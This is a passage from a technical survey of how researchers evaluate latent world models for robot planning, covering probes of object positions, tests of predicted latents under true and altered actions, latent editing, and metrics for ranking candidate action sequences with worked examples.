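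Masip and colleagues applied this probe to four world models on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks in which a robot arm handles objects in a kitchen scene. Three of the models differ in how training prevents collapse, and the fourth is DINO-WM with its frozen encoder. The success rates are for the whole system, with either a deterministic network or a diffusion network, which samples its proposals, supplying the intermediate goals:

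| World model | Object R² beyond the arm | Success, deterministic goals | Success, diffusion goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics (training recovers the action from the latents) | 0.57 | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| DINO-WM | 0.45 | 81.5% | 10.8% |
| SpecWM (training favours latents that change smoothly over time) | 0.42 | 66.0% | 60.8% |
| SIGReg | −0.61 | 6.8% | 3.5% |

With deterministic goals, the corrected R² ranks the models in the same order as their success. An R² of −0.61 means that the probe did worse on new episodes than guessing the mean residual would. A badly fitted probe could also produce this, but another test by Masip and colleagues supports the conclusion without using a probe. They re-rendered the same scene with either the object or the arm moved by 4 cm. Measured by squared distance, moving the object changed the SIGReg model's latent only 1% as much as moving the arm did,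 compared with 10% to 30% in the other models.

The evidence is weaker for the full ranking than for SIGReg's failure. Four models would fall into a given order by chance one time in 24. Masip and colleagues tried six kinds of measurement and highlighted the two that best matched success. If the six were independent, the chance of at least one perfect match would be more than one in five. The order also changes with diffusion goals, where DINO-WM drops to third, apparently because its latents were hard for the diffusion network to predict.

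On Push-T, the SIGReg model had both the best corrected R² for the block's angle (0.97) and the best task score. SpecWM had the lowest R² (0.54) but the second-best task score. SIGReg did poorly on the kitchen task, which may be because the kitchen objects are small, whereas the block dominates the Push-T image. A good object score on Push-T is therefore weak evidence that the same training method will encode objects elsewhere.

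The corrected R² can also mislead. While the gripper holds an object, the arm's position almost determines the object's, so the residual consists of small offsets. The corrected R² may then be low even though the latent encodes the object's position accurately enough for the task. It can remain too high if the residual correlates with something else about the arm, such as whether the gripper is open. Test scenes that vary the object's position independently of the arm would avoid both problems, and a simulator can generate them.

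### Which layer and which frames

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), Joseph, Garrido and colleagues fitted probes to every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2. One task was to distinguish videos of possible events from videos of impossible ones, such as an object vanishing. For V-JEPA 2, accuracy was near 50% in the early layers and rose sharply to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output. In videos of a rolling ball, a linear probe could decode speed from the early layers, but direction became decodable only at about one-third depth. These depths may not apply to position, which is easier to extract from a single frame.

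A score from the best layer can overstate the information available to a planner, because the predictor and the planning score normally use the encoder's output. Choosing the layer on the test data can also inflate the score. Internò and colleagues chose the layer for their orbital result by comparing layers on the same 50 test sets they used for the final score, so the correlation of 0.91 is probably somewhat too high.

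Averaging over image patches can also hide a loss of information. Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between nearby patches in the layers around one-third depth. The probe's R² for direction fell only from 0.97 to 0.92 when it received the average over all patches, but from 0.72 to 0.14 when it received single patches. They also trained probes on one half of the frame and tested them on the other. This worked well only from about one-third depth onwards, so a probe on an earlier layer could score well in the part of the image it was trained on and fail elsewhere.

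Averaging over test frames can also hide a probe's failures. Suppose an object rests in one place in 95% of frames and lies 100 mm away in the other 5%. A probe that always outputs the resting place has a mean error of 5 mm, about half of V-JEPA 2's error in Meta-World, yet it is wrong in every frame in which the object has moved. Its R² of −0.05 reveals the failure. But if researchers pool the squared errors and variances of several objects into one R², the objects that move a lot dominate the result. On LIBERO-Goal, the cream cheese moved in few of the test recordings, and its own R² was negative for all four world models. Researchers can avoid these problems by reporting the error separately for each object, and for frames in which it has moved.

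Rare positions can affect planning more than they affect a probe's average score. Masip and colleagues tested probes on held-out expert demonstrations of Push-T, where the SIGReg model had an R² of 0.97 for both the block's position and its angle. During planning with this model, the pusher left the image in 29% of episodes. The latent then no longer contained the pusher's position, and the agent didn't recover. These episodes accounted for 49 of the 50 that ended with the target almost uncovered. Expert demonstrations probably contain few such frames, so testing a probe on them would miss this failure, which testing on frames from the planner's own episodes would reveal.

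### What a low score can show

A low linear score rules out only an accurate linear readout under the test conditions. According to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, a linear probe can fail even when the model encodes the quantities linearly, if the latent encodes more quantities than it has dimensions and their directions overlap. A low MLP score is better evidence that the latent lacks the information, provided the probe had enough frames and suitable settings.

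Even when probes fail, the encoder may not be the cause, because the image may not show the quantity. Belinkov describes comparing a probe with an upper bound as well as a baseline. For object positions, the upper bound could be a large network trained to predict them directly from the images. If that network succeeds and several well-trained probes on the latents fail, the encoder has probably discarded the position or made it very hard to extract. If the network fails too, the quantity may be hidden or ambiguous in the image, as the cube's yaw may be on OGBench-Cube. A model with a low yaw score can still succeed there, because the task depends only on the cube's position.

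## Do the model's predictions keep and use the position?

In a rollout, the predictor produces every latent after the first, so a probe tested on real images can't show whether the position is still correct after the model predicts the effect of an action.

In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) tested this in LeWM by applying a probe, which they call a decoder, to predicted latents. Their protocol separates the predictor's errors from the decoder's.

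### The frozen-decoder protocol

1. They train a decoder D, a small MLP, to output the simulator's state from the latents of real images, and then freeze it.
2. For each transition in the test episodes, they encode the real next image, which gives z_{t+1}. They also compute the predicted latent ẑ_{t+1} from the current latent and the true action.
3. They decode both latents and compare the results with the true state s_{t+1}:

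E_repr = d(D(z_{t+1}), s_{t+1})

E_pred = d(D(ẑ_{t+1}), s_{t+1})

E_excess = E_pred − E_repr

The error d is the squared error of each state component divided by that component's variance in the training data, averaged over the components. An error of 0.01 therefore corresponds to an R² of about 0.99. If the predictor were perfect, the two latents would be identical and E_excess would be zero, even if the decoder were inaccurate.

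The released LeWM models had these errors:

| Task | E_repr | E_pred | E_excess | E_excess as a share of E_pred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.00260 | 0.00334 | 0.00074 | 22% |
| TwoRoom | 0.00003 | 0.01017 | 0.01014 | 99.7% |
| OGBench-Cube | 0.24421 | 0.24492 | 0.00071 | 0.3% |

On TwoRoom, almost all of the error comes from the predictor. If the agent's positions cover the 224-pixel frame evenly, the typical error per coordinate is about 0.4 pixels for real latents and 6.5 pixels after one predicted step. On Push-T, one predicted step adds little to the decoder's error on real images.

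The protocol has almost no power on OGBench-Cube, where the decoder's own error is more than 300 times E_excess. Let e be the decoder's error on the real latent, and δ the change in the decoded state when the predicted latent replaces the real one. Then

E_excess = mean(δ²) + 2·mean(e·δ)

When e is large, even a slight correlation between e and δ can outweigh the first term. Cheung and He found that some resampled estimates of E_excess on Cube were negative after further training. Averaging over nine state components may be part of the problem, since LeWM's latents encode the cube's position well but barely encode its yaw. Computing the error separately for each component could make the test informative for position.

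The decoder may also have to extrapolate, because it wasn't trained on predicted latents. If these lie where real latents never occur, its output may be wrong for that reason alone. Cheung and He therefore measured latent drift, the distance ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖, which doesn't involve a decoder. Average drift and average E_excess had a correlation of 0.85 across 15 versions of the Push-T model saved during further training. This shows that the trend in E_excess doesn't depend on the decoder. It is weaker evidence against extrapolation, because both measures would rise if the predicted latents moved away from the real ones.

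Refitting the decoder on predicted latents would avoid extrapolation but would hide a planning problem. The planner measures the distance between a predicted latent and a goal latent from the encoder. If the predictor represents position differently from the encoder, a refitted decoder could still recover the position, but the planning score would be wrong.

### Baselines and longer rollouts

A low E_pred may only mean that little changes in one step. Cheung and He compared it with the errors of two simple forecasts, one in which nothing moves and one in which everything keeps its velocity. On Push-T and TwoRoom, LeWM's error was at least 87% lower than either forecast's. On Cube, it was 74% higher than the constant-velocity forecast's.

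The Cube comparison doesn't support that conclusion. The simple forecasts start from the simulator's true state, so they contain no decoder error, whereas nearly all of the model's error comes from the decoder. Even a perfect predictor would have an error about 73% higher than the constant-velocity forecast's. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) avoids this problem by starting the simple forecasts from decoded states too. For its Meta-World tasks, it also counts only transitions in which the object moves more than 5 mm, so objects at rest can't make the error look small.

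Errors after one step can also be a poor guide to errors after five. *LePlanner* (2026) decodes latents into images. Like Cheung and He, it first decodes the real latents to measure how much error the decoder causes. In a TwoRoom example, the squared latent error was 0.101 after the first block of actions and at least 1.85 after later ones. The real agent went through the doorway, while the predicted agent stopped at the wall. On Push-T, the error grew gradually.

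### Giving the predictor the wrong action

A predictor can have a low error without using the action if recent movement is enough to predict what happens next. To test for this, Cheung and He replaced each true action with one from a different transition. E_pred rose 29.1-fold on Push-T, 15.7-fold on TwoRoom and 2.1-fold on Cube, so the action affects the predictions in all three tasks.

The ratios don't show where the wrong action affects the predictions most, because the decoder's error is part of the denominator. Multiplying the ratios by the errors in the table gives an increase in error of about 0.09 on Push-T, 0.15 on TwoRoom and 0.27 on Cube. By this measure, the wrong action has the largest effect on Cube, although Cheung and He describe its predictor as the least sensitive to actions.

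One of the two models in *UWM-JEPA* (2026) fails this test. The paper trained both to predict under given actions and tested whether the sign of a hidden velocity could be decoded from their predictions. Accuracy for the main model was 77.0% with the correct actions and 63.9% with wrong ones. For the comparison model, a recurrent network with the same number of parameters, it was 53.0% whatever the actions were, because the answer was the same for all 500 test cases and was right for 265 of them.

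Passing a wrong-action test shows only that the action changes the prediction, which may still change in the wrong way. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, found that removing or shuffling the actions raised the one-step error in all 20 models they tested. They then restored the simulator to the same state several times and executed a different action sequence each time. Let R contain the real final latents minus their mean, so that it describes only the differences between the action sequences, and let R̂ contain the same for the predicted latents. Two numbers compare them:

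g = ‖R̂‖ / ‖R‖

c = ⟨R̂, R⟩ / (‖R̂‖·‖R‖)

The gain g is 1 if the predicted differences have the right overall size, and the cosine c is 1 if they have the right direction. Together they determine the relative error:

Q = ‖R̂ − R‖² / ‖R‖² = 1 + g² − 2gc

A model that predicts the same outcome for every action sequence has a Q of 1. On TwoRoom, DINO-WM had a nearly perfect gain of 1.048 after five steps, but its cosine was 0.288. Its Q was therefore above 1, which is worse than that of a model that predicts no differences. PLDM had a cosine of 0.967 and a Q of 0.067 on the same task.

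The formula also shows how training can reduce the error without improving the direction. For a fixed positive c, Q is smallest when g equals c, so a predictor with the wrong direction can lower its error by underestimating the effects of actions. When Min and colleagues continued training LeWM's predictor on Push-T with the usual squared error, the gain over 20 steps fell from 0.71 to 0.25, with no clear improvement in direction.

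The predictor can also respond weakly to an action whose effect is plainly visible. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) selected pairs of simulated outcomes in which a different action clearly changed the image. Replacing the action changed the predictor's output much less than adding a random shift to its input latent. The shift was as large as the real difference between the outcomes. This test compares only the size of the changes, not their direction.

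### Scoring the response to a small change in action

Min and colleagues measure differences across the whole latent, which may include much that has nothing to do with object positions. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, proposed a similar test on decoded states, the action-perturbation (AP) score. They reset the simulator to the same state twice and run the same actions both times, except for a small change to the first one. The true response Δ is the difference between the two final states. The model predicts both outcomes, a linear probe decodes them, and their difference is the predicted response Δ̂. Larger true responses receive more weight, and the weighted average simplifies to

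AP = Σ‖Δ̂_i − Δ_i‖ / Σ‖Δ_i‖

A score of 0 is perfect. If the model ignores the change in action, the two predictions are identical and Δ̂ is zero, so the score is 1. But a score of 1 doesn't always mean the model ignored the change, because a response in the right direction but twice the correct size also scores 1. Taking the difference cancels any constant error, so always placing an object 2 cm too far left doesn't affect the score.

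The probe adds its own errors. To estimate their size, Gaggar and colleagues apply the probe to the encoder's latents of the two real outcomes and compute the score again. They call the result the probe floor and describe it as the best score a model could achieve with this probe. The floor isn't a strict limit, since with a smaller perturbation on one task, a model scored 0.41 after two steps, slightly better than the floor of 0.44.

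They used the test to compare three kinds of training data for TD-MPC2, a reinforcement-learning system that plans with a latent world model. They kept the released encoder and retrained only the predictor, each time on 100,000 interactions. The imitation data contain successful expert runs, and the noise-injected data contain the same kind of runs with random noise added to the actions. The workspace-covering data spread over a uniform grid of positions. The two tasks, from Meta-World, were pushing a cube to a goal and inserting a peg into a box. These are the AP scores for a perturbation of size 0.2:

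| Task and number of steps | Imitation | Noise-injected | Workspace-covering | Probe floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, 1 | 0.76 | 1.31 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| Push, 2 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 1.04 | 0.39 |
| Push, 5 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 2.28 | 0.37 |
| Push, 10 | 0.97 | 1.31 | 3.65 | 0.37 |
| Peg, 1 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Peg, 2 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Peg, 5 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 1.53 | 0.19 |
| Peg, 10 | 2.23 | 1.43 | 1.98 | 0.20 |

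Noise injection helps at every length on the peg task, but only at the middle lengths on Push. It likely helps because experts take similar actions in similar situations, so their data rarely include the results of other actions. The grid data, which cover the workspace, produced the worst predictor in most rows, but the test runs came from a trained TD-MPC2 agent and probably resembled the expert data more closely.

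The AP score captures differences between predictors that the ordinary prediction error misses. After one step on the peg task, the imitation and noise-injected predictors had the same state error, 0.025, but AP scores of 0.89 and 0.65 respectively. After ten steps on Push, the noise-injected predictor had the lower state error (0.051 compared with 0.064) but the worse AP score. One weakness of the score is that the state includes the robot hand and gripper as well as the object. Changing the action always moves the hand but often leaves the object where it is, so a model could score fairly well while mispredicting every push. Separate scores for the hand and the object would reveal this.

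Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found a severe failure of this kind in LeWM on Cheetah, a simulated running robot, when testing torso speed rather than position. A linear probe decoded the current speed with an R² of about 0.6 and weakly detected the real effects of altered actions, with an R² between 0.13 and 0.20. For the effects that LeWM predicted over five steps, the R² was between −6.33 and −3.36, far worse than predicting no effect. An error measured on the whole latent would have looked acceptable, because the predicted change had a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89 with the real one. But the part of the predicted change that the speed probe reads was almost unrelated to the real effect and about twice as large. On another task, in which a robot finger spins an object, only one of three LeWM models did worse than predicting no effect.

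### Editing the latent

A probe can decode a position that the predictor never uses. To test whether the predictor uses it, researchers edit the latent so that the decoded position changes, then check whether the predictions change to match.

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, studied two world models of Atari games. IRIS divides each frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer, and DIAMOND generates the next frame with a diffusion network. Linear probes decoded ball and paddle positions from both. Zhang then shifted the hidden state h along the probe's weight direction ŵ:

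h′ = h + αŵ

Zhang reports results of this intervention for one middle layer of IRIS, in the game Breakout. Larger shifts changed the predicted token probabilities more, with a correlation of about 0.97 for the ball and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions, but the evidence is weak because larger shifts in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and Zhang doesn't report a comparison with random directions. The measure, the divergence between the token probabilities before and after the shift, also doesn't show whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

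In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) edited the hidden state of a small recurrent model that predicts the motion of two colliding discs from numerical observations. After a single edit to a disc's velocity, the model continued the intended new trajectory for 12 steps. The method met their criteria in two of three newly trained models, while random edits of the same size failed in all three. Edits to a disc's position also appeared to work, but so did random edits and no edit. The position test was therefore too lenient to show whether the model used the position.

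Moving the latent along one direction may also be too small a change. Joseph and colleagues tried to change the direction of motion encoded in V-JEPA 2. When they used one to five probe directions, the decoded motion was still more than 50° from the target on average. Using about 20 directions reduced this error to 12°. They measured the result with a separately trained probe, so the experiment shows how widely the encoder spreads this information but doesn't test whether a predictor uses it.

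In an informal experiment described in *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, the blogger orikabeli applied such edits to the encoder's activations in LeWM on Push-T and used MLP probes to measure which quantities changed. Shifting the activations along a ridge probe's direction moved the decoded position of the arm (the pusher) by 60 to 340 pixels and left the rest of the scene mostly unchanged. None of the methods could move the block's decoded position without moving the arm's by nearly as much.

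The post's explanation is that the block never moves without the arm in the training data, so the encoder didn't need to separate the two. This fits the asymmetry, since the arm often moves without the block. But the block's position also varies between episodes for reasons unrelated to the arm. The explanation is untested, though training on images with independently placed arms and blocks, as the post suggests, would test it. The experiment used only ten frames and left out the predictor, so it doesn't show which information LeWM's predictions depend on. It does show that a position can be easy to decode but hard to edit. A linear probe decoded the block's horizontal position from the encoder's first layer with an R² of 0.73, but edits became selective only in the last few layers.

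*I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) ran an edited latent through the predictor for the two-link arm in Reacher. Editing a coordinate associated with the inner link also changed the outer link in the next predicted image. Editing the outer link's coordinate had a more local effect. This matches the arm's mechanics, since the inner link carries the outer one.

### When readout and prediction come apart

In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe can decode with what the predictions depend on, without editing any latents. In their simulator, PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes an object whose mass, drag and stiffness change from episode to episode but don't affect its appearance, so the model can infer these properties only from how the object moves and, in some versions, from touch.

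For each property, they report the R² of a linear probe and a slope ratio:

S = (change in the prediction per unit of the property) / (change in the true outcome per unit of the property)

Both slopes come from regressions that control for the starting state and the other properties. S is 1 if the prediction depends on the property as strongly as the real outcome does, 0 if it doesn't depend on the property, and negative if the dependence is reversed.

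The two measures disagreed for drag. In recordings with contact, a linear probe on one model decoded drag with an R² of only 0.12. The probe did better when the object glided freely, but its R² was still far below the 0.99 achieved by a network trained directly on the observations. Yet the model's predictions of how far the object would glide were almost exactly right, with a slope ratio of 1.04. The model may predict this distance without estimating drag separately, because it can extrapolate the slowdown already present in its observations.

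Another version had extra training targets that made the three properties easier to decode. A linear probe recovered drag almost perfectly from the model's latents during glides, but the model wrongly predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

In three further tests, the extra targets improved the readout much more than the predictions. The slope ratios for mass and stiffness concern the predicted effect of a push compared with an alternative action, and the ratio for drag concerns the movement after the finger releases the object:

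| Property | Readout R², baseline | Readout R², extra targets | Slope ratio, baseline | Slope ratio, extra targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Stiffness | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Drag | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

To find out what limited the predictions, Tan and colleagues froze the models and trained new output networks to predict the effect of a push. With the extra-target model, the relative error was 0.34 when they trained the output network to predict future latents, and 0.19 when they trained it on the difference the push makes. Giving the network trained on future latents the true mass, drag and stiffness hardly helped. They conclude that the training objective limits these predictions more than the content of the latents does.

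That conclusion holds for the average effect of a push, but the content still matters for how the effect varies with mass. With the baseline model, training on the difference also reduced the error to 0.19, but the predicted effect barely depended on mass (a slope ratio of 0.06). With the extra-target model, where mass was easier to decode, the ratio was 0.60.

Unlike these hidden properties, an object's position is usually visible in the image, but *JEPA-x* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar separation for position. Training LeWM's encoder to output the true physical state made object positions easier to decode. But a new predictor trained on the frozen encoder's latents produced rollouts about as inaccurate as those without the extra training. The paper's own method instead trains the predictor to match the future physical state as well as the future image. This reduced the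 rollout error, relative to a forecast of no change, from 0.361 to 0.104.

*Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) trained LeWM with an objective based directly on the effects of interventions. The error in the predicted effects was 28.4% lower than in a model trained on the same data without this objective. Training from scratch with the objective made ordinary predictions less accurate, but adding it to an already trained model did not.

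## How is action ranking measured?

A planner compares only planning scores, not decoded positions. Researchers test whether these scores put the candidates in the right order as follows:

1. They choose a start state and a goal image, often two frames from the same recording.
2. They assemble the candidates, typically between 12 and 300 action sequences of equal length.
3. They roll the start latent forward under each candidate and compute its planning score.
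4. They establish a reference order, either by assuming that the expert sequence is best or by executing every candidate.
5. They compare the two orders, repeat the test for many pairs of start and goal, and average the results.

The score in step 3 should be the one the planner uses. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* uses the smallest distance to the goal at any step instead of the distance at the end of the rollout, so a candidate that passes through the goal and then leaves it still gets a good score.

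All the candidates in a comparison also need the same start state. *MA-WAM* (2026) describes a planner for teams of simulated agents that ranks candidates by predicted reward. One test compares predicted with actual rewards on 2,000 recorded snippets, each with its own start state. The average Spearman correlation is 0.81 over eight steps. Some of this agreement may come from the start states, because a team in a strong position tends to collect more reward whatever it does next. The paper therefore adds a test in five settings where the simulator can return to the same state for all eight candidates. The model's choice has lower regret than a random choice in all five.

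### Where the candidates come from

Zhang and Li built one of the most varied candidate sets for Meta-World's reach-wall task. Each case had 32 candidates, two of each of these 16 kinds:

| Candidate | How it is made |
|---|---|
| Expert sequence | The first 30 actions of a scripted expert |
| Noisy expert (3 kinds) | Random noise of size 0.05, 0.15 or 0.35 added to the expert's actions |
| Reversed expert | The same actions in the opposite order |
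| Negated expert | The x, y and z movements with their signs changed |
| Half-zeroed expert (2 kinds) | The first or second half of the actions set to zero |
| Simple movements (6 kinds) | No action, one random action held throughout, or full speed along +x, −x, +y or −y |
| Random | A new random action at every step |
| Sinusoidal | Smooth oscillation along all three axes |

The size of the noise controls how closely a candidate resembles the expert sequence. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* uses noise sizes of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 in one test and entirely random sequences in another.

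An altered sequence can still be a good one. Each action on this task moves the gripper a small distance, and in free space these movements add up to the same total in any order. The reversed sequence could therefore end close to where the original does, whereas the negated sequence would move the gripper the opposite way.

A third source is recordings of other episodes. For each episode, Zhang and Li looked for recorded trajectories that passed near its start state and copied the actions that followed. These action sequences contain realistic movements, but the people or programs that produced them were usually moving toward a different goal.

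Researchers can also log the planner's own samples, since only these show how the model ranks the candidates that come up during a search. Samples from the last round of CEM resemble one another because the search has repeatedly selected for low scores. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* compares scores with true costs at three points in a 30-round search, using 64 of the 300 candidates from the first round, 64 from a middle round and the 30 elites from the last.

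### Assuming that the expert is best

The simpler reference standard is the expert's recorded action sequence. Researchers treat it as the right answer and count how many alternatives the model gives a better score. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* runs this test at up to five points in each expert demonstration, with 100 random alternatives at each point. Because the test doesn't execute the alternatives, it needs only recordings, and the paper could also apply it to 2,958 recordings of a real robot arm from the BridgeData V2 dataset.

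The assumption holds if the expert sequence ends at the goal frame, because its true cost is then zero and no alternative can be better, although some may also succeed. If the goal is further away, the expert sequence covers only the first part of the route, and another sequence may get closer to the goal in the same number of steps.

This happened in Zhang and Li's Meta-World test. The goal was the final state of a full expert run, which was longer than the 30 actions in a candidate. They executed all the candidates and found that the expert's opening actions had the lowest true cost in only 69 of 750 cases. In 619 cases, the best candidate was full-speed movement in the +y direction. The expert probably had to steer around the wall first, while the full-speed movement covered more of the distance to the goal within 30 steps.

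A model that ranked these candidates perfectly would therefore place another candidate above the expert in 681 cases (91%). All of these would count as errors under the expert-is-best standard.

The same doubt applies to part of *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, which compares five-step expert sequences for goals up to 20 steps away. For goals within five steps, it is sound to treat the expert sequence as the best candidate, because the expert passes through the goal frame and the paper's score uses the closest step. For more distant goals, the expert sequence may not be the best candidate, so a poor result may come from the model or from that assumption.

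### Executing every candidate

The stronger standard requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state. The researchers save the complete state, including velocities, then execute one candidate action sequence, measure how far from the goal it ends, and restore the saved state before trying the next. Zhang and Li's main test used four sets of 64 candidates in each of 144 episodes, or about 37,000 executions for one task and one model. With a real robot, returning every object to exactly the same place thousands of times is impractical.

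Execution can also produce a wrong reference if the simulator doesn't match the data. Zhang and Li replayed logged plans from their saved start states on PointMaze, Push-T and Wall and reproduced the outcome every time. But in a separate test on Wall, they found that each action moved the agent twice as far in the released images as in the recorded states. JEPA-WM's top-scored candidate was the best one in 50.8% of cases under the movement rule for the states and in 62.5% under the rule for the images.

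The researchers also have to decide what counts as close to the goal. Zhang and Li divide each error by the limit in the task's success test. For Push-T, the true cost is

J = max(position error / 20, angle error / 20°)

A candidate succeeds exactly when J is below 1.

*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* instead uses the ordinary distance between the final and goal states, over seven equally weighted coordinates. These include the pusher's velocity, which the success test ignores, and they mix pixels with radians. A block turned 90° the wrong way adds at most 1.6 to this distance, about as much as a position error of 1.6 pixels. Under Zhang and Li's cost, the same block has a J of at least 4.5 and clearly fails. A model could therefore get a good ranking score under the seven-coordinate cost while almost ignoring the block's rotation.

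In a maze, straight-line distance can rank a candidate that stops against a wall next to the goal above one that has reached the door. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* therefore ranks candidates on TwoRoom both by straight-line distance and by the shortest route through the door. The choice made little difference on average. For four scoring rules, including the usual latent distance, the average Spearman correlations under the two distances differed by at most 0.016.

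The comparison can also mislead if the true cost and the model's score refer to different moments. In another Push-T test, Zhang and Li based the true cost on the moment when the block covered most of the target, while the model scored only the final step. A candidate that pushed the block into place and then out again would have a low true cost but could deserve a poor planning score. When they repeated the test with the true cost taken from the last step, the model still did worse than a random ranking.

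### A worked example

Suppose a Push-T case has five candidates, with true costs on Zhang and Li's scale:

| Candidate | True cost J | Planning score S | True rank | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.41 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2.0 | 0.60 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 3.2 | 0.55 | 5 | 4 |

The model has the right order except that it swaps A with B and D with E. Both A and B reach the goal, since their true costs are below 1.

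Hit@1 is the share of cases in which the top-scored candidate is truly the best. Here the model scores B highest but A is the best, so this case counts as 0. It would also count as 0 if the model had chosen E, which ends much further from the goal.

Normalised regret takes the size of the mistake into account. Let J(top) be the true cost of the top-scored candidate, J(best) the lowest true cost in the set, and J(mean) the average. Zhang and Li add up the differences over all cases before dividing:

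normalised regret = Σ (J(top) − J(best)) / Σ (J(mean) − J(best))

In the example, the model chooses B, which gives a regret of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The mean true cost is 1.6, so a random choice has an average regret of 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, and the normalised regret is 0.3/1.1 = 0.27. Choosing E would give 2.45, so the measure can exceed 1. Summing regrets across cases before dividing gives more weight to cases where the candidates' outcomes differ a lot.

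The expert percentile ignores the true costs. For M alternatives with scores S_i, it is

expert percentile = (100/M) × number of alternatives with S_i < S(expert)

If A is the expert sequence, B is the only one of the four alternatives with a lower score, so the percentile is 25. If B were the expert sequence, the percentile would be a perfect 0, even though A is better.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of candidate pairs that the model puts in the right order. Five candidates form ten pairs, and the model gets every pair right except A–B and D–E, so its accuracy is 8/10. Some papers instead report Kendall's tau, the share of right pairs minus the share of wrong ones, which is 0.6 here.

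Spearman correlation compares the two columns of ranks. Without ties, it can be calculated from the difference d between each candidate's two ranks:

Spearman = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Four candidates are off by one rank, so Σd² = 4, and with n = 5 the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

| Measure | In the example | Perfect | Chance | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit@1 | 0 | 1 | 1/n | How often is the model's first choice the best candidate? |
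| Normalised regret | 0.27 | 0 | 1 | How much worse than the best is the first choice, relative to a random choice? |
| Expert percentile | 25 | 0 | 50 | What percentage of the alternatives does the model score better than the expert sequence? |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | How often does the model pick the better of two candidates? |
| Spearman correlation | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | How closely does the model's whole order match the true order? |

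Spearman correlation and pairwise accuracy weight mistakes at the top and bottom of the list equally. If the model corrected only the swap of A and B, both metrics would rise to 0.9, Hit@1 would rise to 1 and regret would fall to 0. If it corrected only the swap of D and E, both metrics would also rise to 0.9, but the model would still rank B first. A planner that executes its top-scored candidate benefits only from the first correction. Mistakes near the bottom of the list also rarely matter to CEM, because it depends on which candidates become elites.

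### Related measures

Whether the chosen sequence succeeds often matters more to a planner than whether it is the best available. Zhang and Li therefore also report how often the top-scored candidate succeeds, along with coverage, the share of cases in which at least one candidate succeeds. If coverage is 30%, even a perfect ranking can't produce more than 30% success from those candidates.

Researchers can separate ranking from coverage by counting only the cases in which a successful candidate exists. *IMWM* (2026), which adds a second network, trained on demonstrations, to LeWM's planner, does this with the simulator in place of the predictor. On the tasks it tested this way, which exclude Push-T, latent distance ranked a successful candidate first in at least 95.6% of the searches that had found one. Many episodes could still fail, because this figure excludes searches that found no successful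 candidate. It also doesn't measure the predictor's errors.

*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* reports the percentile rank of the best candidate in the model's order. This resembles the expert percentile, but the best candidate is the one that performs best when executed, not necessarily the expert sequence. *MA-WAM* reports Top-2 accuracy, a more lenient version of Hit@1. With eight candidates, its chance level is 0.25.

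*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* also tests whether the model can identify the recorded actions when they are mixed with 15 random sequences, so chance is 1/16. The paper compares each predicted latent with the latent of the frame that actually followed. The test checks only whether the predictor can distinguish the effects of different actions, so a model could pass it and still rank candidates badly for a distant goal.

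### Ties

Ties between true costs are common when the agent has to touch an object to move it. On OGBench-Cube, random action sequences often miss the cube and leave it in place. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* found sets in which 63 of the 64 candidates had the same true cost. Spearman correlation gives tied candidates their average rank, but it can still be low when the model picks the best candidate. If only one candidate moves the cube closer to the goal and the model ranks it first, the correlation is only 0.21 when the model's other 63 scores all differ. When all the true costs in a set are equal, the correlation is undefined. The paper excludes these sets from its averages and reports no Spearman correlation for Cube.

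Ties also raise the chance level of Hit@1. With 32 distinct candidates, a random ranking would put the best one first in 3.1% of cases. In Zhang and Li's Meta-World test, the chance level was 6.0%, mainly because the set contained two identical copies of the full-speed movement and either one counted as a hit. On Push-T, Zhang and Li dropped 132 of 750 cases because all the candidates had the same true cost.

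*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* doesn't count a tied alternative as beating the expert, so a collapsed model that gave every candidate the same score would get an expert percentile of 0, the best possible result. Counting each tie as half a win for the alternative would give this model a percentile of 50, which is chance level.

Zhang and Li handle this problem differently in a test of recorded Push-T actions against 31 alternatives. They count ties for first place as successes but calculate the chance level from each model's own ties. This chance level was between 4.8% and 5.8% for the three models they tested, and it would be 100% for a collapsed model. For normalised regret, they take the first candidate in the list when scores are tied. This is harmless if ties are rare, but if there are many, the result depends on the order of the list.

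### How many cases are enough

A ranking from a single case is weak evidence, especially with few candidates. Random scores for five candidates would reach a Spearman correlation of 0.8 or more in one case out of 15. With 64 candidates, correlations from random scores have a standard deviation of about 0.13, so a correlation of 0.8 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

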